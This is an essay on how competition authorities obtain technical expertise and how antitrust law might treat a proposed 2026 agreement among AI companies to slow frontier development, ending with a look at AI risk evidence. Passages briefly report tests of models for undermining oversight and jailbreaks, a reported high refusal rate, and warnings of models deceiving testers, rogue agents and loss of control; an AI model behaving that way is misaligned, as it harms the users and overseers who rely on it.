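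The office has since lost staff. Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025) reports that the agency dismissed about a dozen employees in one day, some of them from the Office of Technology. In May 2025 the FTC's chairman said he wanted to cut the agency to about 1,100 staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Says He Wants to Reduce Agency Staffing Levels by 15%* (2025). According to FTC figures, the agency had the equivalent of 1,292 full-time staff in 2024 and 1,225 in 2025. Congress then cut its funding by a tenth, to $383.6 million for 2026. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC asks for its previous level of funding and 1,183 posts. The Office of Technology has an acting chief, and the FTC does not appear to publish a headcount for it.

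The CMA's unit grew faster, reaching 15 data scientists within six months (CMA, 2019) and almost 50 people by 2022. Burges Salmon's *Competition and Markets Authority releases strategic update*, a law firm's summary, gives a total of more than 80 in April 2024. That total includes behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists, and far fewer than 80 could assess a browser's defences. The CMA hired RET2 to do that in 2022, although it already had one of the largest technical units of any competition authority. The CMA (2023) described the team within the unit that gave technical advice on investigations as relatively small.

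By April 2025 the CMA had put its technical staff into a new directorate for data, technology and insight, according to its *Driving business and investor insight across our work* (2025). The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows that its total staff then fell from 1,130 to 1,001 full-time equivalents in the year to March 2026, mainly through a voluntary exit scheme. Menon (2026), in *Digital markets unit at UK's CMA has shrunk*, found that the unit responsible for the largest technology companies had lost 16% of its staff since the start of 2025, when it gained its new powers. Specialists are difficult to replace because median pay and benefits at the CMA came to about £67,000, a fraction of what leading AI companies offer an experienced researcher.

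The European Commission's competition and digital departments jointly enforce the Digital Markets Act. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2020, it planned for about 80 staff across all professions. It does not appear to publish how many of them are engineers. The competition department has had a chief economist and a team of specialists since 2003, after the EU courts annulled three of its merger decisions in a single year, partly because of weak economic analysis. The courts have not yet annulled a comparable series of its decisions because of weak engineering analysis.

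Most of the Commission's technical expertise is outside its competition department. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's research service, helps enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The AI Office is part of the digital department. The Commission can also appoint outside experts and auditors to monitor compliance with the Digital Markets Act.

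Several French regulators share a team of technical staff called PEReN, the centre of expertise for digital regulation. It writes software and analyses data for bodies such as the competition authority, the privacy regulator and the broadcasting regulator, and has no enforcement powers. This gives small authorities access to data scientists they could not afford or keep busy alone. But PEReN answers to government ministers, while the authorities it serves are independent of them, which could matter in a case where the government has an interest.

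### Do any of them evaluate AI models?

Evaluating an AI model means testing what it can do and how it behaves, for example whether it helps with a cyberattack or resists attempts to hijack it. The FTC and the CMA employ people who understand machine learning, but neither appears to have a team that evaluates models. The CMA's annual report describes in-house data scientists who support cases, use AI agents to find harm to consumers, and look for signs of bid-rigging in public contracts. Using AI in this way takes different skills from judging how dangerous a model is.

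The FTC has come closest to assessing a safety claim about AI in a consumer protection case. Workado advertised that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. Independent testing put the figure at 53%, little better than guessing, and the FTC ordered Workado to stop making misleading claims. The claim was easy to check because anyone with enough labelled texts could measure the software's accuracy. A claim that a model might deceive its developers is harder to check because it doesn't include a figure to test.

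Two of the other bodies do have evaluators. The AI Office has a unit for the safety of general-purpose models, and the AI Act lets the Office demand access to a model and test it. PEReN takes part in INESIA, France's counterpart to other countries' public AI testing institutes. A competition official at the Commission could therefore ask a colleague in the digital department what a safety test shows. Sharing the evidence is harder, because EU law generally limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which officials collected it.

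### Experts who monitor a firm's promises

An authority that lacks a skill can have the firm pay for someone who has it. The CMA did this with Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to stop Chrome from accepting third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. Google said the change would protect privacy. Advertisers and publishers complained that it would give Google an advantage, because Google would still have its own data about users. The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, and in February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google instead of deciding whether the plan broke the law.

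Google promised to design the replacement tools under the oversight of the CMA, which consulted the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator. It also promised not to favour its own advertising business and to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could object. A monitoring trustee, ING Bank, checked that Google complied with these commitments. The consultancy S-RM assisted ING as technical expert, because a bank cannot inspect the controls on a browser maker's internal data.

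The CMA's reports in early 2024 listed dozens of unresolved concerns about the new tools. After Google switched off the cookies for 1% of Chrome users, companies across the advertising industry tested the tools. In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies for everyone, and in April 2025 it also dropped a plan for a new prompt asking users about them. The CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025.

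The arrangement cost the CMA little because Google paid the trustee and the expert. The CMA had approved both of them, and they reported to it, with access inside Google that no outside consultant could have had. The arrangement was also quick to set up, since no one had to win a lawsuit first. But the expert checked whether Google kept its promises, which is narrower than testing whether removing cookies protects privacy as much as Google said. No authority ruled on that claim, and none had to once Google dropped its plan to remove cookies.

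A firm that has not agreed to monitoring can resist it. In 2005 the European Commission appointed the computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a shortlist supplied by Microsoft, to check whether the company's technical documents let rivals connect their servers to Windows. He found the documents unusable, and in July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million for failing to comply. In 2007 the EU court annulled the provision that had created his post. The CMA avoided a similar challenge because Google had agreed to monitoring.

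### Technical committees set up by a court

American judges have gone further and given engineers a standing role in enforcing a judgment, issued against Microsoft in November 2002. The case concerned how the company had protected its Windows monopoly against rival software, including web browsers. The judgment required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with its servers, so that rival servers could communicate with those computers too. Microsoft could withhold details if disclosing them would compromise the security of particular systems, such as encryption or anti-virus software.

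Three experts in software design made up the technical committee. The government side chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff, and had to let them read its source code and interview its employees. In return, the committee and its staff kept what they saw confidential.

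The committee's engineers tested the documents that Microsoft gave its licensees by trying to build working software from them, and found large gaps. Microsoft began to rewrite the documents in 2006, and the judge extended the judgment several times, from 2007 to May 2011. An authority relying on its own lawyers would probably have seen thousands of pages of documentation and assumed that Microsoft had complied.

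The judgment also forbade anyone to use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. This made it safer for Microsoft to be candid with them, but if Microsoft had disputed a finding, the government would have had to prove the point again with other witnesses. Microsoft had to do most of the rewriting, so the slow pace was less the committee's fault than it appears.

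In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, after ruling a year earlier that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had argued that sharing the data would endanger users' privacy. The judgment creates a technical committee with expertise in fields such as software engineering, artificial intelligence, economics, and data privacy and security. Nobody who has worked for Google in the previous six months may join, and members may not work there for a year after leaving the committee.

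This committee has to advise on the safeguards, including how to strip personal details from the data and how secure a recipient's systems must be, whereas the Microsoft committee mostly checked whether documents were complete. Google appealed in January 2026, and the committee does not appear to have published any findings, so nobody can yet say whether it handles a contested privacy claim better than the Commission's experts did in Europe. It will also have to find people who know search engines well but do not want to work for Google soon afterwards, and there are few of them.

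### Asking the specialist regulator

EU law sometimes requires a competition authority to consult the public body with expertise in the subject. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop combining data on users' Facebook activity with data from its other services and from outside websites unless users freely agreed. The order relied partly on the EU's data protection law, which Meta argued only data protection authorities could apply.

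The EU's highest court ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023) that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant firm breaks data protection law when it needs this to establish an abuse. It must follow a procedure, though:

1. The authority checks whether the data protection regulator or a court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. It cannot depart from such a decision, but it may draw its own conclusions under competition law.
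2. It must consult the regulator if the scope of that decision is unclear or the regulator is examining the conduct. It must also do so if no one is examining the conduct but the authority itself suspects a breach.
3. The regulator must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not reply or does not object, the competition authority may continue alone.

The Bundeskartellamt contacted the German and Irish data protection authorities in 2018, and none objected. Meta ended its challenge in 2024, after changing how it handled the data. The ruling prevents two public bodies from contradicting each other, and its third step stops a slow regulator from blocking a case. However, a regulator that gives no view has not tested anything, and the competition authority must then rely on its own understanding of a technical subject.

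The French case on Apple's tracking prompt shows how another regulator can help a competition authority by answering its request for advice. In 2020 advertising associations complained to the Autorité de la concurrence about Apple's plan to make iPhone apps ask permission, in a window Apple designed, before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. They said the window would cut their income. The Autorité asked the CNIL, the French privacy regulator, for advice, and the CNIL thought a clear choice would benefit users. In March 2021 the Autorité refused to suspend the plan but continued to investigate. The requirement has applied since April 2021.

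In March 2025 the Autorité fined Apple €150 million for the way it had introduced its tracking prompt, while accepting that the prompt's aim was legitimate. The prompt did not collect the consent that French privacy law requires, so apps had to show a second one. Users had to confirm a decision to allow tracking, but not a decision to refuse it. The Autorité considered this complexity unnecessary, partly because the CNIL had advised in its second opinion, in 2022, that modest changes would let Apple's prompt collect the required consent too.

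The privacy regulator supplied the less restrictive alternative, which a competition authority would have struggled to design and defend by itself. Apple had also applied a looser standard to itself, at first not asking iPhone users to consent to its own personalised advertising. In December 2022 the CNIL fined it €8 million for a related breach.

Advice from a specialist regulator costs the competition authority almost nothing, and the regulator has no stake in the industry's profits. The advice did not cause the delay in France, since the final decision came almost three years after the second opinion. But a specialist regulator has its own mission, and a privacy regulator will naturally give more weight to privacy than to an advertiser's costs. The Autorité sensibly took the CNIL's view of what the prompt did for users and made its own judgement about competition. Confidential documents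 can be a difficulty, because the authority may need the firm's agreement or a legal basis to share its whole file.

### Experts appointed by the court

A judge can also appoint an expert who works for neither side, as the Court of Justice did in the *Wood Pulp* case. In 1984 the Commission had decided that some forty producers of wood pulp, most of them from outside the European Community, had colluded. It based this largely on the fact that their prices moved together. The Court commissioned one expert report on whether the prices had moved in parallel and another on how the market worked. The experts concluded that the structure of the market explained the pattern better than collusion did. In March 1993 the Court annulled most of the decision.

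The reports changed the outcome, which the Court could hardly have reached by checking the Commission's reasoning for contradictions. The method is slow, however, and the case took more than eight years. The question was economic, but the procedure also works for engineering questions, and the judges in Hilti could have used it.

In the United States, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges appoint experts. In civil cases the parties usually pay them, in shares that the judge sets. Each side can question the expert before and during the trial, so this is the one arrangement in which the firm and its opponent can both openly challenge the neutral adviser's reasoning. Apple had no such opportunity with RET2. The expert can see both sides' files under a protective order, which limits who may read secret documents.

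Judges rarely use their power to appoint an expert. In a survey published in 1993 by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the American federal courts, about four in five trial judges said they had never done so. Many thought that finding evidence was the parties' job. Where judges had appointed an expert, the outcome of the case almost always agreed with the expert's advice. This suggests that the experts were useful, but also that whoever selects the expert may in effect decide the case. Experts are divided on the risks of advanced AI, so the two sides would fight hardest over that choice.

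### What surveys have measured

The best evidence on how the authorities compare is a survey by the International Competition Network, which brings together competition authorities from around the world. It surveyed its members between November 2020 and February 2021 and found that some had gone far in adopting digital tools while others were just starting (International Competition Network, 2022). The survey covered the authorities' own digital methods and did not measure how well they judged other people's technology.

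In March 2024, more than 20 agencies sent representatives to Washington for the International Competition Network's first global meeting of technologists, according to the network's *Building Digital Capacity to Strengthen and Support Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024). The FTC reports that they compared ways of hiring experts, and two dozen agencies signed a joint statement on building technical capacity. The CMA's *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022), an authority's account of its own success, describes how its unit helped with cases and draws lessons for other agencies.

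No study appears to have reviewed a set of past cases to see whether the technical judgements were right, or whether authorities with more engineers made fewer mistakes. Such a study would be difficult because nobody can learn whether a claimed danger was real while the ban stays in place. The American telephone network is one of the few cases where someone could have checked, because it was opened to outside equipment.

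## The proposed agreement to slow frontier AI

Since September 2026, American antitrust officials have faced a safety claim about the pace of AI development, though neither the FTC nor the CMA appears to have staff who evaluate AI models. The heads of four competing AI companies said publicly that the industry was improving its models too fast and should slow down. An agreement to do so would limit competition among those companies, and safety would be its main justification.

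### A proposal made in public

The idea first reached a wide public through the companies' staff. On 28 July 2026 a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, according to Willison (2026). It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials.

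Congress was already considering a much smaller step, which would let AI companies share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed the measure. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption does not appear to have become law.

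On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the staff statement by arguing that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He worried that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within as little as six months. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, he wrote, but they would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

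*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals replied within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Two days later Altman added that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

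*Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to join, citing legal liability and competition. Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal either, although the head of its AI business, Mustafa Suleyman, called the industry's change of mind responsible. Meta's chief scientist had signed a request to the government, but this is less inconsistent with Zuckerberg's refusal than it looks, because American antitrust law protects such requests, whereas Amodei was proposing talks among competitors.

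These refusals matter for safety as well as for law, because a slowdown by four companies would reduce the danger only if other developers did not catch up. Amodei acknowledged this about China, writing that democracies could slow down only as much as their companies' lead over Chinese projects allowed. The same limit applies to Meta, which is well funded and has made no commitment.

### Washington's reaction

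Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, responded on 15 September at an event in Washington, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulations would protect established companies from newcomers, and that an exemption would let those companies stop competing with one another as well. Ferguson gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

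Ferguson questioned the companies' motives but did not discuss whether AI was as dangerous as Amodei said. His suspicion is reasonable because an agreed slowdown would help whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the leading company also has the most to lose if its rivals use the slowdown to catch up, so its lead alone does not show that it is insincere.

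President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises large technology companies, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt them from antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to build defences against competitors.

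According to Law360, the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked for much less, namely permission to hold conversations, which would not legalise a promise to improve models more slowly.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

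Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the case on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

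The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns. They do not need to dispute the danger because of the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers' society. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

The plaintiffs will find it hardest to prove that an agreement exists. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to state facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and showing only that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Musk's "Dario is right" commits him to nothing, and none of the three executives who replied to Amodei named a rate, a date or a limit. Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence", which could refer to tests and outside checks that nobody considers illegal.

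Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it refers to weeks of contact that the public did not see. If the judge thinks it suggests an agreement, the plaintiffs can demand documents showing what the companies discussed. The Supreme Court has also inferred an agreement from an open invitation. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict cheap showings of their films. The distributors did so, and the Court held that it was enough that each took part in the plan knowing the others had been invited. But those distributors had changed their terms, and the plaintiffs in this case have to show that the AI companies actually slowed down.

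The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before they could have lost much. They may do better with their request for an injunction, which requires only a threat of harm. The waiver request is also weak evidence of guilt, because careful companies ask about lawful plans too. If asking counted against them, fewer would consult the authorities.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the judge had not certified a class by early October, and no ruling appears to have followed. The judge may well end the case without hearing any evidence about AI risk. The judge will dismiss the suit if there was no agreement, and an agreement that the judge treats as a naked restriction is illegal whatever its purpose. The judge could consider evidence about safety only under the full rule of reason, and then only to show a benefit to competition.

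### Why a slowdown resembles a cartel

A cartel usually raises prices by producing less. AI developers compete largely on how good their models are, so an agreement to improve them more slowly would give customers less for the same price. Antitrust law protects competition over quality and innovation as well as over price.

The Justice Department applied this principle to cars in 1969, when it accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement barred such agreements. The EU treaty is more explicit, because Article 101 lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among its examples of prohibited conduct. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this rule. They and Daimler, which escaped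 a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required.

The carmakers' agreements made the air dirtier, whereas the AI companies say their agreement would protect the public. The engineers' case suggests that this difference may not matter under American law.

The economic argument for a slowdown is that each developer would be willing to go slower if the others did, but one that slows down alone loses customers without removing the danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party acting in its own interest leaves all of them worse off. Members of a price-fixing cartel are in the same position, as each would charge more if the others did. A competition authority would therefore need evidence about the danger, beyond this argument, to tell a slowdown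 that protects the public from one that only protects profits.

Informal approval from the White House would not solve the companies' legal problem. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their buying programme. The Supreme Court said that officials could not grant immunity without authorisation from Congress.

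The FTC could act against a proposal that nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with financial analysts to tell his main competitor how the two could end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. Amodei's case is different because he asked for government permission. The FTC does not appear to have opened an investigation.

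### Joint tests, shared warnings and common standards

Competitors can cooperate on safety without agreeing how fast to improve their products. Each form of cooperation carries its own risk to competition.

| What the companies do together | What each can still decide alone | Main risk to competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test each other's released models | When to release new models, and what to charge | Revealing plans for unreleased products |
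| Share warnings about attacks and dangerous behaviour | When to release new models, and what to charge | Talks that drift into commercial plans |
| Write a common safety standard | How to meet the standard, and how far to exceed it | Established firms writing terms that newcomers cannot meet |
| Agree on a slower rate of improvement | Prices, and features within the limit | Less competition on quality, which customers pay for |

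In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the tests could examine the models' underlying behaviour. They published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for, among other things, invented facts and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

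Neither company's models performed best throughout. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made up more answers.

The exercise gave customers information they would not otherwise have had, and it slowed neither company. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, before the results came out. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. A competition authority would have little reason to object to this kind of cooperation. It would need to look more closely if companies tested each other's unreleased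 models, because the testers would learn when a rival's next product was coming and how good it was.

In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and differs from data on prices or business plans. In 2015 Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law, initially for ten years. Warnings about how an AI model deceives its testers, or about a new method of hijacking it, are similarly technical.

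Companies can use a safety standard to exclude competitors by controlling who votes on it, even if the danger it addresses is real. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code, arguing that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal to admit plastic conduit, which failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the liability of Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers. An AI safety standard would be less likely to exclude competitors if smaller developers and outside scientists could vote too.

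### The missing guidelines

American companies once had general guidance on such cooperation. In April 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaborations among competitors, including "safety zones" where the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts of comparable ability remained outside the collaboration.

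The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, saying these no longer reflected the law or current technology. The FTC voted three to two for the withdrawal, which Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, opposed. The agencies offered no replacement and referred businesses to the statutes and court decisions.

The old guidelines would have reassured companies that test each other's models, but they would not have protected an agreement to slow AI development, because their safety zones excluded agreements that courts condemn without a detailed market analysis. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. The inquiry appears to have produced nothing yet, and lawyers were still calling for guidance in November.

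Neither the European Commission nor the CMA appears to have said how it would treat an AI slowdown. Either could exempt one if the companies proved that it met the four conditions described at the beginning, including that customers get a fair share of the benefit and that every restriction is indispensable. If the danger is as serious as Amodei says, AI subscribers would benefit from avoiding it, as would everyone else. The companies would find it harder to prove that only a joint slowdown would work, because they would have to explain why testing, delayed releases or public regulation would not be enough.

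The CMA has already relaxed this approach for climate change. Its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements lets companies count the climate benefits to all British consumers instead of only to those who buy the product. The CMA also offered to advise companies on planned agreements, and said it did not expect to fine those that had discussed an agreement with it and followed its advice. It could make a similar offer to AI companies. But companies can use decades of published science to estimate the benefits of a climate agreement, and nothing comparable exists for slowing AI development.

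### The case for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can cite the Supreme Court, which has told industries seeking special treatment to ask Congress for it. Only a statute can stop private suits like Buist, whatever the FTC and the Justice Department think. Without a statute, the companies most willing to slow down would carry the greatest legal risk.

Congress could also make an exemption conditional. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for mobilising industry, provides a model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the chairman of the FTC and find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 for pandemic supplies. Under a similar waiver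 for AI, the sponsoring agency would decide the safety question, and the Justice Department would decide whether a less restrictive alternative existed.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks that would not need an exemption. An exemption for safety talks could also be used to hide commercial ones, unless officials attended the meetings and kept records, as the Defense Production Act requires.

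### The case for guidance and review letters

Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, and it would reassure companies about forms of cooperation that are probably lawful already. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The department can respond quickly. During the pandemic it promised to answer some requests within a week, and in July 2020 it cleared a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about facilities for making antibody treatments.

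A letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the department can later change its position. In 2015 it cleared a new patent policy at the IEEE, an engineering standards body, but five years later, under a different president, it withdrew much of that support in a second letter. AI companies would be unwise to rely on a letter for a slowdown lasting several years. A letter about joint testing would be safer, and easier to write because the department would not need to know how dangerous the models are.

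### The case for changing nothing

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One is a 1984 law that requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason and limits members that notify the agencies to single rather than triple damages. The law does not cover agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it would not cover a slowdown.

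Any company may also slow down by itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they only wanted favourable regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards the principles he was proposing.

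Sacks's test is only partly fair. A company that refuses to slow down may still believe in the danger, because by pausing alone it would lose customers and do little for safety. Whether it delays one dangerous model is a better test, since that reduces a risk the company itself creates.

### The case for public regulation

Regulators could impose the same limits on every developer, including those that refuse to cooperate. The companies would then not need an agreement with one another, and officials with technical staff would decide how much caution is enough. In June Amodei had already called for binding rules, like those of the US aviation regulator, that would require frontier models to pass technical tests. His November essay sets out principles for legislation.

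Karpf also prefers outside rules and doubts that the industry should police itself. Even the plaintiffs in Buist say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. But Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry applies here too, because a small company may not be able to afford the testing department that a large one can. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by applying the rules only to developers of the most capable models. The greater obstacle is that the president has rejected such rules. Like a private agreement, American regulation would not bind Chinese developers.

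### Whether safety is the agencies' business

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports their answers without attributing them to individuals. Almost all rejected a statutory exemption, and the most common view was that existing law was adequate but guidance would help.

One contributor objected to letting agencies weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefit. The contributor wrote that the engineers' case arguably barred such balancing, which was in any event "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". The contributor also argued that accepting safety as a justification would invite others based on social and economic aims unrelated to competition, but still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw guidance once it goes out of date.

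Others were more confident in the existing rules. One thought that the rule of reason could deal with legitimate cooperation, and that prompt review letters would reassure companies and set limits. They opposed a general exemption because industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another agreed that ordinary principles would work, but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. A third thought a standard-setting organisation could address the safety concerns within current law. A fourth wanted regulation because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not favour safety.

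The objection about remit is persuasive for the United States, but not for the EU, where Article 101 tells the Commission to weigh an agreement's benefits once the companies have proved them. The objection about expertise depends on what the agency has to decide. Distinguishing a joint test from an agreement on pace takes ordinary antitrust skill, because the main question is whether each company remains free to release what it wants. Deciding how much slower is safe enough would take knowledge of AI that no competition authority appears to have. OpenAI's leaders faced that question at the end of November, when they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

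## The evidence for frontier AI risk and what an authority could do with it

An AI company that wanted a competition authority to accept a slowdown, or a refusal to release a model, would have to show that the danger was real. It could offer tests of its models' capabilities, its own risk reports, records of incidents, and forecasts. Outsiders can check some of this evidence, but the company usually holds the most informative part.

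### What a test score settles

Developers test whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Many of these tests are question sets or hacking exercises that a program can mark, while others imitate an attack. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes tests in which novices carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. Developers also decide in advance which abilities require more safeguards, so the company that sells a model sets the standard for judging it.

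Anyone can repeat a published test on a commercially available model. Outsiders cannot normally test unreleased models, and developers keep many biological tests secret because the questions could help an attacker.

In October 2026, for example, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The removal therefore doubled the new model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five-sixths of its gain over the previous model.

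Those figures suggest that the removal had an effect, but a small one compared with one generation's progress. They do not show whether the model could break into a network that people are defending, or whether an attacker could restore the lost skill by training the model on the missing material. Moonshot has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can try this and check the 81%. Nobody outside Moonshot can check the 90.5% without the version trained on the removed material, so an authority assessing the claim should ask for that version first.

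Companies mostly use tests to show that a model is not dangerous. A model that fails simple hacking exercises is unlikely to be able to shut down a power grid, but one that passes them may or may not be able to. As models improve, fewer tests can rule out dangerous abilities, a concern raised in the online essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Researchers at METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

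High benchmark scores can also exaggerate what a model does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, based on benchmarks, with the length OpenAI and Google observed inside their own companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Specialists can usually agree on a score but disagree about how much danger it implies.

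### Two versions of a risk report

Some developers publish reports that combine test results with arguments about how likely a disaster is. Outsiders can check the arguments but seldom the evidence. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and noted that the company relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

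Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger, the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because models now passed nearly all of its best tests. The worry is that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors until people lose control.

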